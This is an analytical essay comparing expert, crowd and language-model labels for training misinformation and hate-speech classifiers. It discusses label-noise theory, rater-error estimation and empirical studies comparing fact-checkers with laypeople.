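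The journalist-trained classifier's failure is fairly ordinary, but it is surprising that the crowd-trained classifier's AUC was slightly higher on BuzzFeed's threads than on its own dataset. Perhaps mostly true and mostly false stories are easier to tell apart than events with mean ratings of 1.9 and 1.4. The 35 threads may also have happened to be ones the classifier handles well. With a standard error of 0.09, its AUC on a much larger set of similar threads could easily be 0.6, which would be a typical drop.

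Researchers could test some of these explanations with existing data. CREDBANK includes all thirty ratings of each event, so researchers could train classifiers on the mean of one, three, ten or thirty ratings per event, using the same events each time. If averaging made the crowd's labels useful, performance on new threads should rise with the number of raters and then level off. To find out whether journalists' labels would have done as well, researchers would need both groups to judge the same threads at the same time and answer the same question.

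## Other classifiers trained on both expert and non-expert labels

In Buntain and Golbeck's study, the crowd and the journalists labelled different threads, so the test can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the threads. Other researchers have had experts and non-experts label the same texts, mostly for tasks other than detecting misinformation. To interpret their results, we need to know how wrong labels affect a classifier.

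### How wrong labels reach a classifier

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by studying travellers and the results of searching their luggage. Searches sometimes miss hidden goods, so some of the official's examples have the wrong label. If each label is independently wrong with the same probability, and that probability is below ½, the official can still learn a nearly correct rule by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples.

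Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why this works. Suppose a classifier is wrong about a proportion R of items. It disagrees with a label when exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens at a rate of

R(1 − e) + (1 − R)e = e + R(1 − 2e).

If 30% of labels are wrong, a classifier that is wrong about 10% of items disagrees with 34% of the labels, and one that is wrong about 20% disagrees with 38%. The better classifier still looks better, but the gap between them has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 4. Smaller gaps take more examples to detect, and the number of examples that guarantees a good result is proportional to

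1/(1 − 2e)².

This is about 1.6 for labels that are 90% reliable, 6.25 for 70% and 25 for 60%. One label that is 90% reliable is therefore worth about four that are 70% reliable or sixteen that are 60% reliable. These ratios are only a rough guide to how a real classifier behaves, because the formula gives a number of examples that is always sufficient.

The four 70%-accurate labels have to be on four different items. If the raters all judged the same item independently, it would take nine of them for the majority to be right 90% of the time. Fewer labels are enough when they are spread across items because training the classifier averages out some of the labeling errors across similar items.

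This only works for errors that are unrelated to the items' features. Suppose a tenth of all stories are false stories from verified accounts, and raters label 70% of these true. On all other stories, 80% of their labels are right. A perfect classifier would disagree with 25% of the labels (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2). A classifier that was perfect except for labeling every story from a verified account true would disagree with 21% (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2), so a developer would choose the worse classifier. Collecting more labels would make this mistake more certain, and so would taking a majority vote among many raters, because the vote would label nearly all of the verified accounts' false stories true.

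If raters accepted only 40% of those stories, the perfect classifier would again disagree with the fewest labels. Diochnos describes this milder case, called Massart noise, in which the error rate varies between items but always stays below ½. It resembles Condorcet's competence condition, but raters must be right more often than wrong on every kind of item, not just on average. The perfect classifier is then sure to rank first, but the noise can still change the order of imperfect classifiers.

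Diochnos shows that if hostile raters control a random 20% of the labels and reverse whichever of these they like, the developer needs no more examples than if the 20% had been random errors. Hostile raters do much more damage if they can also plant items of their own. The planted share must then be below 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, to guarantee that a classifier is wrong less than 10% of the time.

### More labels or more items

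Three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time produce a majority label that is right 78.4% of the time. By the formula, that label is worth about two individual labels, so if new items are free, it is better to have each rater label a different item. If finding an item costs about as much as a label, the two strategies are equally good, and if it costs more, three labels per item is better.

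Selecting items to rate can take many judgements. CREDBANK's screening stage took about 450 for every event it kept, so collecting thirty accuracy ratings per event probably added only modestly to the work.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, compared buying one label per item with buying several, using 12 datasets whose correct labels were known. They simulated careless raters by reversing labels at random, then trained decision trees on the results. When labels were 60% reliable and an item cost three times as much as a label, spending the same money on five labels per item instead of one produced better classifiers on 11 datasets and a tie on the other.

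Repeated labelling sometimes worked better even when new items were free. On a mushroom dataset, with 100 examples and 60% reliable labels, relabelling them helped more than adding new ones. With 50 examples and 80% reliable labels, adding new ones was better. The formula doesn't predict the first result, probably because it assumes that the developer chooses from a fixed list of rules. A decision tree can keep growing branches to fit individual wrong labels, so it may benefit more from clean ones. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) cites research finding that the best choice depends on how flexible the classifier is. It also proves that, for the paper's own method, one label on each of many items is better once the raters are good enough.

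A developer can also relabel only some items. Sheng and colleagues found that choosing those on which raters disagree most wastes money. If raters are right 60% of the time and split 600 to 400 on an item, the majority is almost certainly right, but the item would still be chosen because of the disagreement. An item with three labels, all wrong in the same way, would be passed over. Their best method chose items whose correct label was in doubt according to both the existing labels and a preliminary classifier. Classifiers trained on the resulting labels averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% when the extra labels were spread evenly across all items.

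The researchers simulated all of these errors and made them independent of both the item and the other raters, leaving correlated errors to future work. Their best method would collect few extra labels for a hoax that fooled all of its first raters, because those raters would agree.

### Estimating error rates without reference labels

If some raters are more accurate than others, a developer would like to give them more weight, but it is expensive to test them on items with known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing any of the answers. They developed it for patient records, where the truth may never be available. The method has four steps:

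1. Treat the majority vote on each item as a provisional label.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with the provisional labels.
3. Use these rates to weight the raters' answers, and recalculate the probability that each item is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the provisional labels, until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose that Anna is right about 95% of stories, while Ben and Carl are each right about 70%. The developer doesn't know this. Out of 100 stories, all three agree on 47, Ben and Carl outvote Anna on 11, Anna and Carl outvote Ben on 21, and Anna and Ben outvote Carl on 21. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that half the stories are true and that each rater is equally accurate on true and false ones. (The full method estimates these quantities too, which makes it suitable for credulous raters.)

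Anna agrees with the majority on 89 stories, and Ben and Carl on 79 each. If these were their true accuracies, then when Ben and Carl outvoted Anna, the odds that they were right would be (79/21)²/(89/11), or about 1.75 to 1, which is a probability of 64%. In the next round, Anna therefore gets 36% credit for each of those 11 stories, instead of none.

| Round | Anna's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Carl's | Probability that Ben and Carl are right when they outvote Anna |
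|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89.0% | 79.0% | 64% |
| 1 | 88.0% | 74.6% | 54% |
| 2 | 88.3% | 73.2% | 50% |
| 3 | 88.8% | 72.7% | 47% |
| Final | 95.0% | 70.0% | 22% |

By the third round, the method produces Anna's label rather than that of the other two. Reaching the final values takes many more rounds, and Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". The resulting labels are right 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the majority vote.

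Anna agrees with Ben on 68 stories and with Carl on 68, but Ben and Carl agree with each other on only 58. If the raters' errors are independent, two raters can agree on more than half of the stories only if both tend to be right, so the rater whom the others agree with most, in this case Anna, must be the most accurate.

That reasoning fails if Ben and Carl share errors. Suppose each is still right 70% of the time, but both are wrong on 14 stories instead of the 9 expected if their errors were independent. Every pair then agrees on 68 stories, so the method estimates that all three raters are 80% accurate and uses the majority label. Ben and Carl outvote Anna on 16 stories, although she is right about 13 of them, and only 84% of the final labels are right. If Ben and Carl always made the same mistakes, the method would estimate that they were both 100% accurate and that Anna was 68% accurate.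 In a crowd judging news, Anna could be the one worker who looked up a story while the others relied on the same first impression.

A few expert-labelled examples can help show how much weight to give each rater. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, used such examples to estimate workers' error rates and weighted their labels accordingly. The combined labels were about 4 percentage points more accurate than majority voting at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 3.4 points more accurate at judging which of two events came first. In the example of Anna, Ben and Carl, this method would identify Anna as the best rater. But the weights still assume that raters make mistakes independently, so if enough raters shared Ben and Carl's mistakes, they would outweigh her anyway.

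The method also needs several labels per item. With only one, the majority vote is that rater's answer, so every rater appears perfect. Khetan and colleagues avoid this problem by training a classifier on the labels and comparing each rater's answers with its predictions. Someone who answers at random will agree with the classifier less often than a careful rater. In their experiments on images, with a fixed budget and free images, buying one label each for as many images as possible worked best. For news, comparing raters with a classifier could reinforce shared errors. If most raters trust verified accounts too much, the classifier will learn the same bias, and their method will give less weight to the raters who don't share it.

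### Emotions in headlines

Snow and colleagues also ran one of the fairest comparisons of expert and non-expert training labels. Six experts had rated news headlines for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and for how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers to rate 100 of the same headlines in the same way, collecting ten ratings of each. They then trained a simple program that gives every word the average score of the headlines containing it. They tested it on 900 other headlines against the average ratings of the five experts whose labels they had not used for training.

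The table shows correlations with those five experts, averaged over the seven scales.

| Source of labels | The labels themselves | Predictions of a program trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| One worker per headline | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Ten workers per headline | 0.69 | 0.19 |

Single workers were clearly worse judges than single experts, but their labels trained a slightly better program. The researchers suggest this is because labels from one worker per headline can still come from several workers, whose biases partly cancel, whereas one expert's biases affect all 100 headlines. For example, an expert who finds every mention of North Korea frightening will teach the program that "North Korea" signals fear. The reference labels came from other experts, so they can't explain the workers' advantage.

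Even the best program had a correlation of only 0.19, and 100 headlines contain few examples of any particular word. Each expert-trained version also used only one expert's labels. Averaging several experts' labels would have reduced their individual biases too, so the experiment doesn't show that ten workers are better than a panel of experts.

### Hate speech and abusive comments

For *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) had feminist and anti-racism activists label 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither. Workers on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower then labelled the same tweets, and Waseem combined their answers by majority vote. The workers labelled 5.8% of the tweets racist, compared with 1.4% for the activists, and 19% sexist, compared with 13%.

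Waseem concludes that expert labels train better classifiers. With patterns of characters as input, the activist-trained classifier had an F1 score of 91.2 out of 100 and the crowd-trained one 86.4. But each classifier was tested on labels from its own group, and the activists' labels were easier to guess. Always answering "neither" would score 77.8 against the activists' labels and 70.8 against the crowd's. The crowd-trained classifier beat its baseline by more (15.6 points, compared with 13.5), although the activist-trained one had less room to improve.

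The features that were useful provide better evidence in favor of the activists' labels. Waseem estimated each tweet author's gender from their choice of words. Using only this estimate raised the score on the crowd's labels from 70.8 to 76.6, but did not change the score on the activists' labels. The crowd's labels were therefore partly predictable from the writer's apparent gender. If this pattern came from labeling errors, a classifier would learn those errors as part of what makes a tweet hateful.

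The crowd's labels matched the activists' labels much more closely when the workers were unanimous. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.34 for majority votes and 0.70 for unanimous ones. Waseem suggests using experts mainly for the tweets that the crowd disagrees on. This would save a lot of expert time, but it would miss any tweet that every worker misjudged in the same way.

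The largest comparison is in *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* (Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues, 2021), which covers 85,000 comments on the website of the *Rheinische Post*, a German newspaper. Each comment has a decision from the newspaper's moderators and judgements from five crowd workers. A classifier trained to predict whether at least three of the five workers would reject a comment had an AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.791 for one trained to predict the moderators' decisions.

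The researchers warn that these scores can't be compared directly, because each classifier was tested on its own kind of label. They suspect that the moderators' decisions were harder to predict because moderators often know which accounts need watching, while the classifiers read only the comment. Classifiers trained on other labels also tended to score higher when tested on the crowd's labels. Crowd labels may have been easier to learn in Buntain and Golbeck's study too.

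The researchers also tested the classifiers on comments that professional moderators had labeled at another newspaper, *Der Standard*. A classifier trained on comments that at least two workers had rejected had an AUC of 0.65, which was better than chance but far below its 0.889 on the crowd's own labels. Most of what it learned from the crowd's labels therefore did little to help it predict the moderators' labels.

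### When the question changes the labels

The design of the labelling form can also cause differences between labels, which these comparisons attribute to the raters. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. One version asked about both on a single screen, and the others separated the questions in different ways. Across the five versions, the share of tweets labelled offensive ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%, and the share labelled hate speech from 26.8% to 33.5%.

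The effect on the classifiers was smaller. Those trained on the single-screen labels detected offensive language with 77% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, compared with 79–80% for the others. This gap of 2–3 points still matters when the difference between expert and crowd labels is only a few points. The *Rheinische Post*'s moderators decided whether to publish comments as part of their job, while the crowd workers filled in a research form with quality checks.

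Classifiers can also differ greatly when the sets of labels they are trained on contain similar shares of each label. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, compared the majority's labels with the minority's on posts that five workers had each labelled as sexist or not. Using the minority's labels instead of the majority's raised the share of posts labelled sexist by only 2.9 percentage points, to 34.3%. But it raised the share that a trained classifier called sexist from 31% to 43% with one language model, and from 28% to 49% with another.

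The researchers interpret this as classifiers amplifying a small bias, but at least part of it has a simpler explanation. The switch reversed the label of every disputed post, about a third of all posts, and the total barely changed because the reversals in each direction nearly cancelled out. So a developer who sees that a crowd and a panel of experts labelled similar shares of stories false should not assume that they picked the same stories.

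### Zika rumours and the division of labour

Health misinformation seems a natural case for expert labels, because few laypeople can judge whether an insecticide causes birth defects. In *Catching Zika Fever*, Ghenai and Mejova (2017) divided the work between experts and a crowd. Health experts supervised the choice of six claims about the Zika virus that the World Health Organization or the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked. One was that vaccines cause microcephaly, a condition in which babies are born with unusually small heads. An automatic search for topics in the English-language tweets from a collection of 13.7 million found none of these claims, so the researchers wrote search queries for each one by hand.

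Crowd workers then labelled each tweet the queries found as spreading the rumour, correcting it or doing neither. At least three workers labelled each tweet, and they agreed 88% of the time on average. The job suited non-experts because they only had to recognise whether a tweet claimed that vaccines cause microcephaly, without needing to know what causes it.

The classifier had an F1 score of about 0.94 when the training and test data covered the same six rumours, though the researchers acknowledge that this is inflated. When they trained it on five rumours and tested it on the sixth, its scores for detecting rumour tweets ranged from 0.17, for the claim that Americans are immune to Zika, to 0.69. Ghenai and Mejova conclude that developers need expert-labelled data on the topic in question. The most informative feature was the number of links to advocacy websites, which the researchers had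 identified by hand.

The study didn't train any classifier on experts' labels of the tweets, so it can't show that these would have been better than the crowd's. It does show that experts can help without labelling thousands of items, since six expert verdicts, combined with the crowd's reading of each tweet, produced labels for over 26,000 distinct tweets. The weakness of this approach, shown by the low scores on unseen rumours, is that somebody has to identify each new rumour before the crowd can start labelling.

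### Why crowds won some comparisons and experts others

These studies seem to disagree largely because they used different people's judgement as the reference. Waseem and the German researchers mainly measured how well a classifier could reproduce the labels of the group that trained it. Raters who called every comment with an exclamation mark abusive would get a perfect score on that measure, because a classifier could easily learn their rule. The higher scores for the activists and the German crowd could therefore reflect how predictably each group labelled, and they don't show which group was right.

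Only the headline experiment both kept the texts the same and tested every program against the same outside reference. Its results favoured the workers, but the task suited them unusually well. Most people can tell whether a headline is sad, the workers' own reactions are relevant evidence, and there are no hidden facts for an expert on emotion to look up.

Labels from ten workers per headline trained a better classifier than labels from one, but even with one worker per headline, most of the workers' disadvantage as judges no longer affected the classifier. The single expert's labels lacked variety. A developer who can afford only expert labels might therefore get better results by dividing the items among several experts than by having one expert label everything, even if that expert is slightly more accurate than the others.

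Expert knowledge is decisive when laypeople are wrong more often than right about a recognisable kind of item, because the classifier then learns their mistakes. Waseem's gender result suggests that something like this can happen with hate speech. In misinformation, it is most likely with claims that sound more credible to people who know little about the subject. An expert can correct the labels on those claims, and crowd labels may be good enough for the rest.

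### Labels from language models

Developers can now also get training labels from language models. At the prices in the sentiment-analysis study, the same budget can label well over a hundred times as many examples with a model as with crowd workers. By the formula for random errors, sixteen labels that are 60% reliable are as useful as one that is 90% reliable. A model's random errors would therefore hardly matter at these prices, but its errors on particular kinds of story would matter a great deal because extra labels would not remove them.

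A model is like the lone expert in the headline experiment because the same tendencies affect all its labels. Asking it the same question five times doesn't produce five independent ratings. The Dawid–Skene method would overestimate the model's accuracy because its labels are consistent, as it did with Ben and Carl. Using several models could help, but only to the extent that they mislabel different stories.

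In a small test of a model's judgement, Pandya and colleagues took 200 posts on which annotators had disagreed and had an expert decide whether each minority label was a reasonable opinion or a mistake. GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than today's models, gave the same answer as the expert 87% of the time. This is encouraging for tasks where the answer is in the text, but it is weaker evidence that models can judge misinformation, which often requires other sources. On the evening of the Toronto rumour, a model without access to other sources could only have judged whether a Prince concert sounded plausible. A model that searches the web could do some of the research that makes expert labels valuable, though it might also rely on the same misleading reports as everyone else.

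Developers may prefer to have people check a model's suggested labels. Kern and colleagues warn that the reviewers may rely too much on the suggestions. The labels would then contain the model's errors that a person had approved. The same could happen without the developer's knowledge if crowd workers consult a language model on their own. Thirty workers who all used the same model might provide little more information than the model alone.

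## Experiments in which laypeople and fact-checkers judged the same articles

If researchers treat fact-checkers' verdicts as the truth, a crowd cannot score higher than the fact-checkers. When the fact-checkers call a true story false and the crowd calls it true, the researchers count the crowd's answer as an error.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by holding out one fact-checker's ratings and testing whether the crowd or another fact-checker predicts them better. The crowd can do better because every fact-checker makes some individual errors, while such errors mostly cancel out in a large crowd's average. The number of laypeople needed to match a panel of experts is called the rater equivalence. But the test measures agreement with fact-checkers, which doesn't always mean being right. If every fact-checker relies on the same mistaken press release, one who repeats the mistake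 will predict the held-out ratings better than a crowd that avoids it.

Researchers could also collect judgements early and score them once the facts have settled. This excludes stories that never settle, and someone, often a journalist, still has to decide what the later evidence shows. Researchers can also use questions whose answers anyone can look up, such as the state capitals in Prelec and colleagues' experiments, but the result then depends heavily on which questions they choose. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, point out that it is much easier to tell whether the earth is round or a cube than whether the Pacific's maximum depth is 34,000 or 36,000 feet.

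### How far fact-checkers agree

Allen and colleagues hired three freelance fact-checkers, who spent up to half an hour researching each of 207 news articles. The checkers rated how true, reliable and unbiased each article was, among other things, and the researchers averaged each checker's answers into one score per article. The average correlation between two checkers' scores was 0.62. It was 0.56 on the 109 political articles and 0.69 on the other 98.

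The checkers also classified each article as true, misleading or false, or said they weren't sure. All three gave the same answer for 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. On average, a pair of checkers therefore agreed on about 63% of the articles. The published Fleiss kappa of 0.38, which measures agreement beyond chance, implies that a pair would have agreed on about 41% by chance.

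One checker seems to have caused much of the disagreement. The correlations for the three pairs of checkers ranged from 0.53 to 0.81 and averaged 0.62, so the remaining correlation must also have been close to 0.53. This means two checkers agreed closely with each other and much less with the third. With so few experts, replacing one could substantially change the standard that a crowd has to meet.

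After a trial batch of 20 articles, the researchers discussed the largest disagreements with the checkers and found reasoned differences of opinion rather than carelessness, but many of these differences averaged out. A separate panel of four journalists rated the same articles, with an average correlation of 0.67 between pairs of journalists, and the two panels' mean ratings had a correlation of 0.81. Noise in individual ratings would have limited the correlation between panels to about 0.86 even if their underlying opinions had been identical. The two panels therefore held nearly the same collective view, though they could still have shared some errors.

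A developer can therefore improve expert labels by averaging several checkers' ratings, just as with crowd labels. If the checkers were equally reliable, one checker's ratings would correlate at about 0.79 with the mean ratings of a very large panel, and the mean of three checkers' ratings at about 0.91.

Comparisons between fact-checking organisations give mixed results. Allen and colleagues cite one study that found a correlation of 0.66 between the ratings of FactCheck.org and PolitiFact, and another that found agreement between well-known organisations as low as 0.47. But an analysis of 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact found that the two generally agreed, according to an abstract quoted in beSpacific's *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*.

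One reason for high agreement may be that organisations choose claims they can check. *Fact-check?* describes research in which claims were chosen only if they were checkable and evidence was available. Another possible reason is that most published verdicts are negative. Only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' rated a claim true or mostly true. If we group all other verdicts into one class, two organisations with these rates would agree on about 66% of claims by chance. Allen and colleagues used articles selected by Facebook's algorithms rather than by fact-checkers, so many of them may have been harder to settle.

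The shortage of true verdicts also depends on how an organisation chooses which claims to check. Wisconsin Watch, one of the 39 organisations in the collection that *Fact-check?* uses, answers readers' questions with a yes or no, and it found the claim true in 73.7% of its checks in that collection. A crowd's score against an archive of published fact-checks could therefore change a lot if the archive came from a different kind of organisation, even an equally accurate one.

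### Laypeople who read only the headline

Allen and colleagues wanted articles like those a platform would send to fact-checkers. Facebook gave them 796 links, chosen automatically to favour articles that were widely shared, concerned civic or health topics, or seemed likely to be misleading. The researchers removed 299 that made no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence and 34 that no longer worked, then drew 207 at random from the rest.

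In February 2020, 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk each rated 20 of these articles, which gave about 100 ratings per article. They used the same seven scales as the fact-checkers but saw only the headline and lede. Half of them also saw the publisher's web domain. They averaged 36 seconds per article, so few can have done any research. The researchers paid everyone a flat amount and offered no bonus for matching the fact-checkers, because a bonus would have exposed the crowd to the same accusations of political bias that the fact-checkers face. The flat payment also gave people no reason to guess what others would say.

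The researchers then simulated crowds of 2 to 26 people by drawing ratings at random, always with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. They compared each crowd's mean rating with the mean of the three fact-checkers. When the publisher was visible, crowds of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers, not significantly below the correlation of 0.62 among the fact-checkers themselves. Crowds of 22 reached 0.66, which was significantly above the correlation among the fact-checkers. Without the publisher's name, crowds of 12 reached 0.57.

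The researchers also tested how well the crowd's mean rating separated articles that most fact-checkers called true from all the others. With 26 people, the AUC was 0.86 when they saw the publisher and 0.83 when they didn't. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.92 for the 102 articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and between 0.74 and 0.78 for the 105 on which they disagreed. Some of the crowd's apparent errors on the disputed articles may be errors in the reference labels, since a different set of three fact-checkers could have reached a different majority.

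To turn the ratings into yes-or-no labels, the researchers chose a cut-off using some of the articles and tested it on the rest. The resulting labels matched the fact-checkers' majority for 82.6% of articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74.2% of those on which they were not. The best cut-off was slightly above the middle of the scale, which suggests that the crowd was a little too trusting.

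These results apply to crowds, not to individual participants, who often misjudged headlines. At the rate the researchers paid, ten ratings cost only about $0.90 per article. This excludes the cost of finding suspicious articles, which Facebook had already identified.

Allen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not audit how Facebook chose the articles, and that it might have supplied easy ones to make crowdsourcing look good. As a check, they analysed an earlier set of headlines chosen by researchers, and crowds did substantially better on those. Facebook's articles were therefore harder than at least one set used in academic research, though they may have been easier than those platforms usually have to judge.

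### Why the comparison favoured the crowd

The crowd's correlation of 0.66 and the fact-checkers' correlation of 0.62 are not comparable. The researchers compared the crowd's ratings with the average of three fact-checkers' ratings, but compared each fact-checker's ratings with those of one other fact-checker. Individual errors partly cancel in an average, so anyone's ratings would correlate more strongly with it than with a single fact-checker's.

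We can estimate the size of this advantage. Put the three checkers' ratings on a common scale with variance 1, and let ρ be the average correlation between two of them. The mean of the three then has variance (1 + 2ρ)/3. The crowd's average correlation with a single checker is its correlation with the mean multiplied by the square root of this variance:

0.66 × √((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3) ≈ 0.57.

The same formula gives the score that one fact-checker would get against the mean of three others like them.

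| Rater or crowd | Correlation with the mean of three checkers | Correlation with one checker |
|---|---|---|
| 8 laypeople, publisher shown | 0.58 | 0.50 (estimate) |
| 12 laypeople, publisher hidden | 0.57 | 0.49 (estimate) |
| 22 laypeople, publisher shown | 0.66 | 0.57 (estimate) |
| One fact-checker | 0.72 (estimate) | 0.62 |

The fact-checker does better than all three crowds in both columns. Larger crowds would come closer. If the correlation keeps rising as it did between 8 and 22 people, 50 laypeople would correlate with a single fact-checker at about 0.60.

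The paper's supplement compares crowds with single fact-checkers, which allows a check on this estimate. In that comparison, the average of fifty laypeople did slightly worse than one fact-checker, according to *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021), a study in which new raters judged these articles and another team's. The correction predicts this result. Allen and colleagues' conclusion that a small crowd "can match the performance of fact-checkers" is therefore too strong, but it is still remarkable that people who glanced at a headline came so close to someone who researched the article.

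The correction also changes the result for political news. Allen and colleagues found that the crowd agreed with the fact-checkers about as much on political articles as on others, and concluded that it did particularly well on politics compared with the checkers. If the crowd's correlation with the checkers' mean rating was 0.66 on both, the corrected figures are about 0.55 on political articles, where the checkers' correlation with one another was 0.56, and 0.59 on the others, where theirs was 0.69. The crowd came closer to the checkers on politics only because the checkers agreed less with one another there.

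### Party, knowledge and reflection

Allen and colleagues also compared crowds made up of different kinds of people. Participants agreed more with the fact-checkers if they knew more about politics or scored higher on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people reconsider an intuitive but wrong answer. Crowds of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than crowds of Republicans did.

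Yet a crowd of 26 drawn only from the better half of participants on any of these measures did not do significantly better than the mixed crowd. Using only the better half did roughly halve the number of people needed to reach the fact-checkers' 0.62. The averaging formula, T + S/n, predicts this pattern if better-informed people have less rater noise (S) but about the same shared errors (T) as everyone else.

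The party difference is harder to interpret. Republicans may have made more mistakes, or the fact-checkers may have shared some of the Democrats' political assumptions, and either would make Republicans agree less with the checkers. Republicans also agreed less on non-political articles, so bias towards their own party is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers advise caution because their participants were not a representative sample of Americans.

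In *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds* (2024), laypeople each rated the accuracy of 20 tweets. The study compares plain averages of their ratings with statistical estimates of how a fully representative crowd would have rated each tweet. Using these estimates could make crowd labels fairer to groups who rarely do online work, but not necessarily more accurate, since a representative crowd can also share an error.

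### New stories from low-quality sources

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) examined whether crowds could identify false news soon after publication, when a platform would most want to act, and reached a less favourable conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob*.

Every day, the researchers used a news aggregator to find the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each of three groups of low-quality publishers: left-leaning, right-leaning and without a clear political slant. They sent the full articles to about 90 Americans recruited through a survey firm. Six professional fact-checkers also judged each article, according to *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?*, a summary by CSMaP, the New York University centre that ran the study. Both groups had to answer within 72 hours of publication. The study collected 12,883 lay judgements of 135 articles.

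The reference label was the fact-checkers' most common verdict. As a benchmark, the researchers measured how often one checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox*, an article by members of the team, gives these results for crowds of up to 25 people:

| Method | Agreement with the fact-checkers' verdict | Benchmark: one fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| Most common lay verdict, random or politically balanced crowds | below 63% | 72.8% |
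| Most common lay verdict, people with high political knowledge | 64% | 72.8% |
| Best machine-learned combinations of lay answers | 68% | 69.4% |

The benchmark is lower in the last row because the researchers evaluated the machine-learning methods on a different set of articles. Two of these methods reached 68%, one with crowds of 25 ordinary people and the other with only 10 people who knew a lot about politics. Most of the others did no better than the simple rules.

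The simple rules gained surprisingly little from having many raters. If 25 equally competent people voted independently on two options and the majority was right 63% of the time, each person would be right only about 53% of the time. Either most people could barely tell true articles from false ones, or many were wrong about the same articles. Errors in the fact-checkers' verdicts would also have lowered the crowd's score.

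The benchmark in this study also has problems, but unlike in Allen and colleagues' study, it is unclear which side they favour. As Resnick and colleagues explain, the researchers scored crowds against the whole panel but each fact-checker against only the other panel members. A smaller panel's verdict is probably less reliable, which would make the benchmark too low and so favour the crowd. But the researchers treated ties as "not misinformation", which could have had the opposite effect.

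The number of articles also limits what we can conclude. Resnick and colleagues calculate that if a method's true accuracy were 65%, its score on 135 articles could easily be 8 percentage points higher or lower. The gap of about 10 points between simple crowds and one fact-checker suggests that fact-checkers were better, but the 1.4-point gap for the best machine-learning methods is far too small to show this.

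### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Correcting the benchmark in Allen and colleagues' study removes much of the apparent conflict, because a single fact-checker then does at least slightly better than the crowd in both studies. The crowd still came closer to the fact-checker in one study than in the other, and several differences in design could explain this.

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
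|---|---|---|
| Articles | Flagged by Facebook, from mainstream and low-quality publishers | Most popular of the day from low-quality publishers |
| Age when rated | Often months or years | At most 72 hours |
| Text shown to laypeople | Headline and lede | Full article |
| Lay answers combined by | Mean of ratings on seven scales | Most common verdict, or machine learning |

The choice of articles probably matters. *A Modest Ox* reports preliminary, unpublished evidence that ordinary people are much better at judging news from mainstream publishers than from low-quality ones. When the articles come from a mixture of publishers, a rater who simply trusts respectable-looking headlines will often be right. This strategy is much less useful when every article comes from a publisher known for false stories. Showing the publisher's name raised the correlation in Allen and colleagues' study by only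 0.03 to 0.06, but the style of the headlines may have already revealed much of the same information.

When an article is rated could matter even if raters do no research. By the time Allen and colleagues' participants saw an old article, some may have heard how the story turned out. Godel and colleagues' participants judged stories that fact-checking organisations had often not yet examined. The fact-checkers in that study faced the same difficulty, which may be one reason even a professional agreed with the others less than three quarters of the time. Scoring the early judgements against facts that emerged months later would show whether the professionals were more accurate or only agreed more with one another.

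The amount of text seems less likely to explain the gap. Godel and colleagues' participants received more information, which would normally help them. The full articles could have hurt their judgments by making false claims more persuasive, but neither study tested this.

How the researchers combined the answers may also have contributed. Credulous raters distort a majority vote more than they distort the mean ratings and AUC that Allen and colleagues used. Some of the machine-learning methods may have done better than simple voting because they could correct for credulity.

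### Which experts, and which crowd

Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, compared crowds with two kinds of expert. They chose 50 popular articles about climate and the environment, partly because scientists largely agree about the underlying facts. Three climate scientists, three journalists, 49 journalism and media students and 26 freelancers from the Upwork platform rated the credibility of every article from 1 to 5. The researchers advised raters to spend no more than 10 to 15 minutes on each article, far longer than Allen and colleagues' participants took.

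The table gives correlations with the mean rating of each expert group.

| Raters | Journalists | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 15 students | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 15 Upwork workers | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| The other three experts | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Both crowds predicted the journalists' ratings better than the scientists did, but they predicted the scientists' ratings less well than the journalists did. A researcher who used only the journalists as the reference could therefore conclude that laypeople judge climate news better than climate scientists do, while one who used only the scientists could conclude that journalists judge it better than laypeople do.

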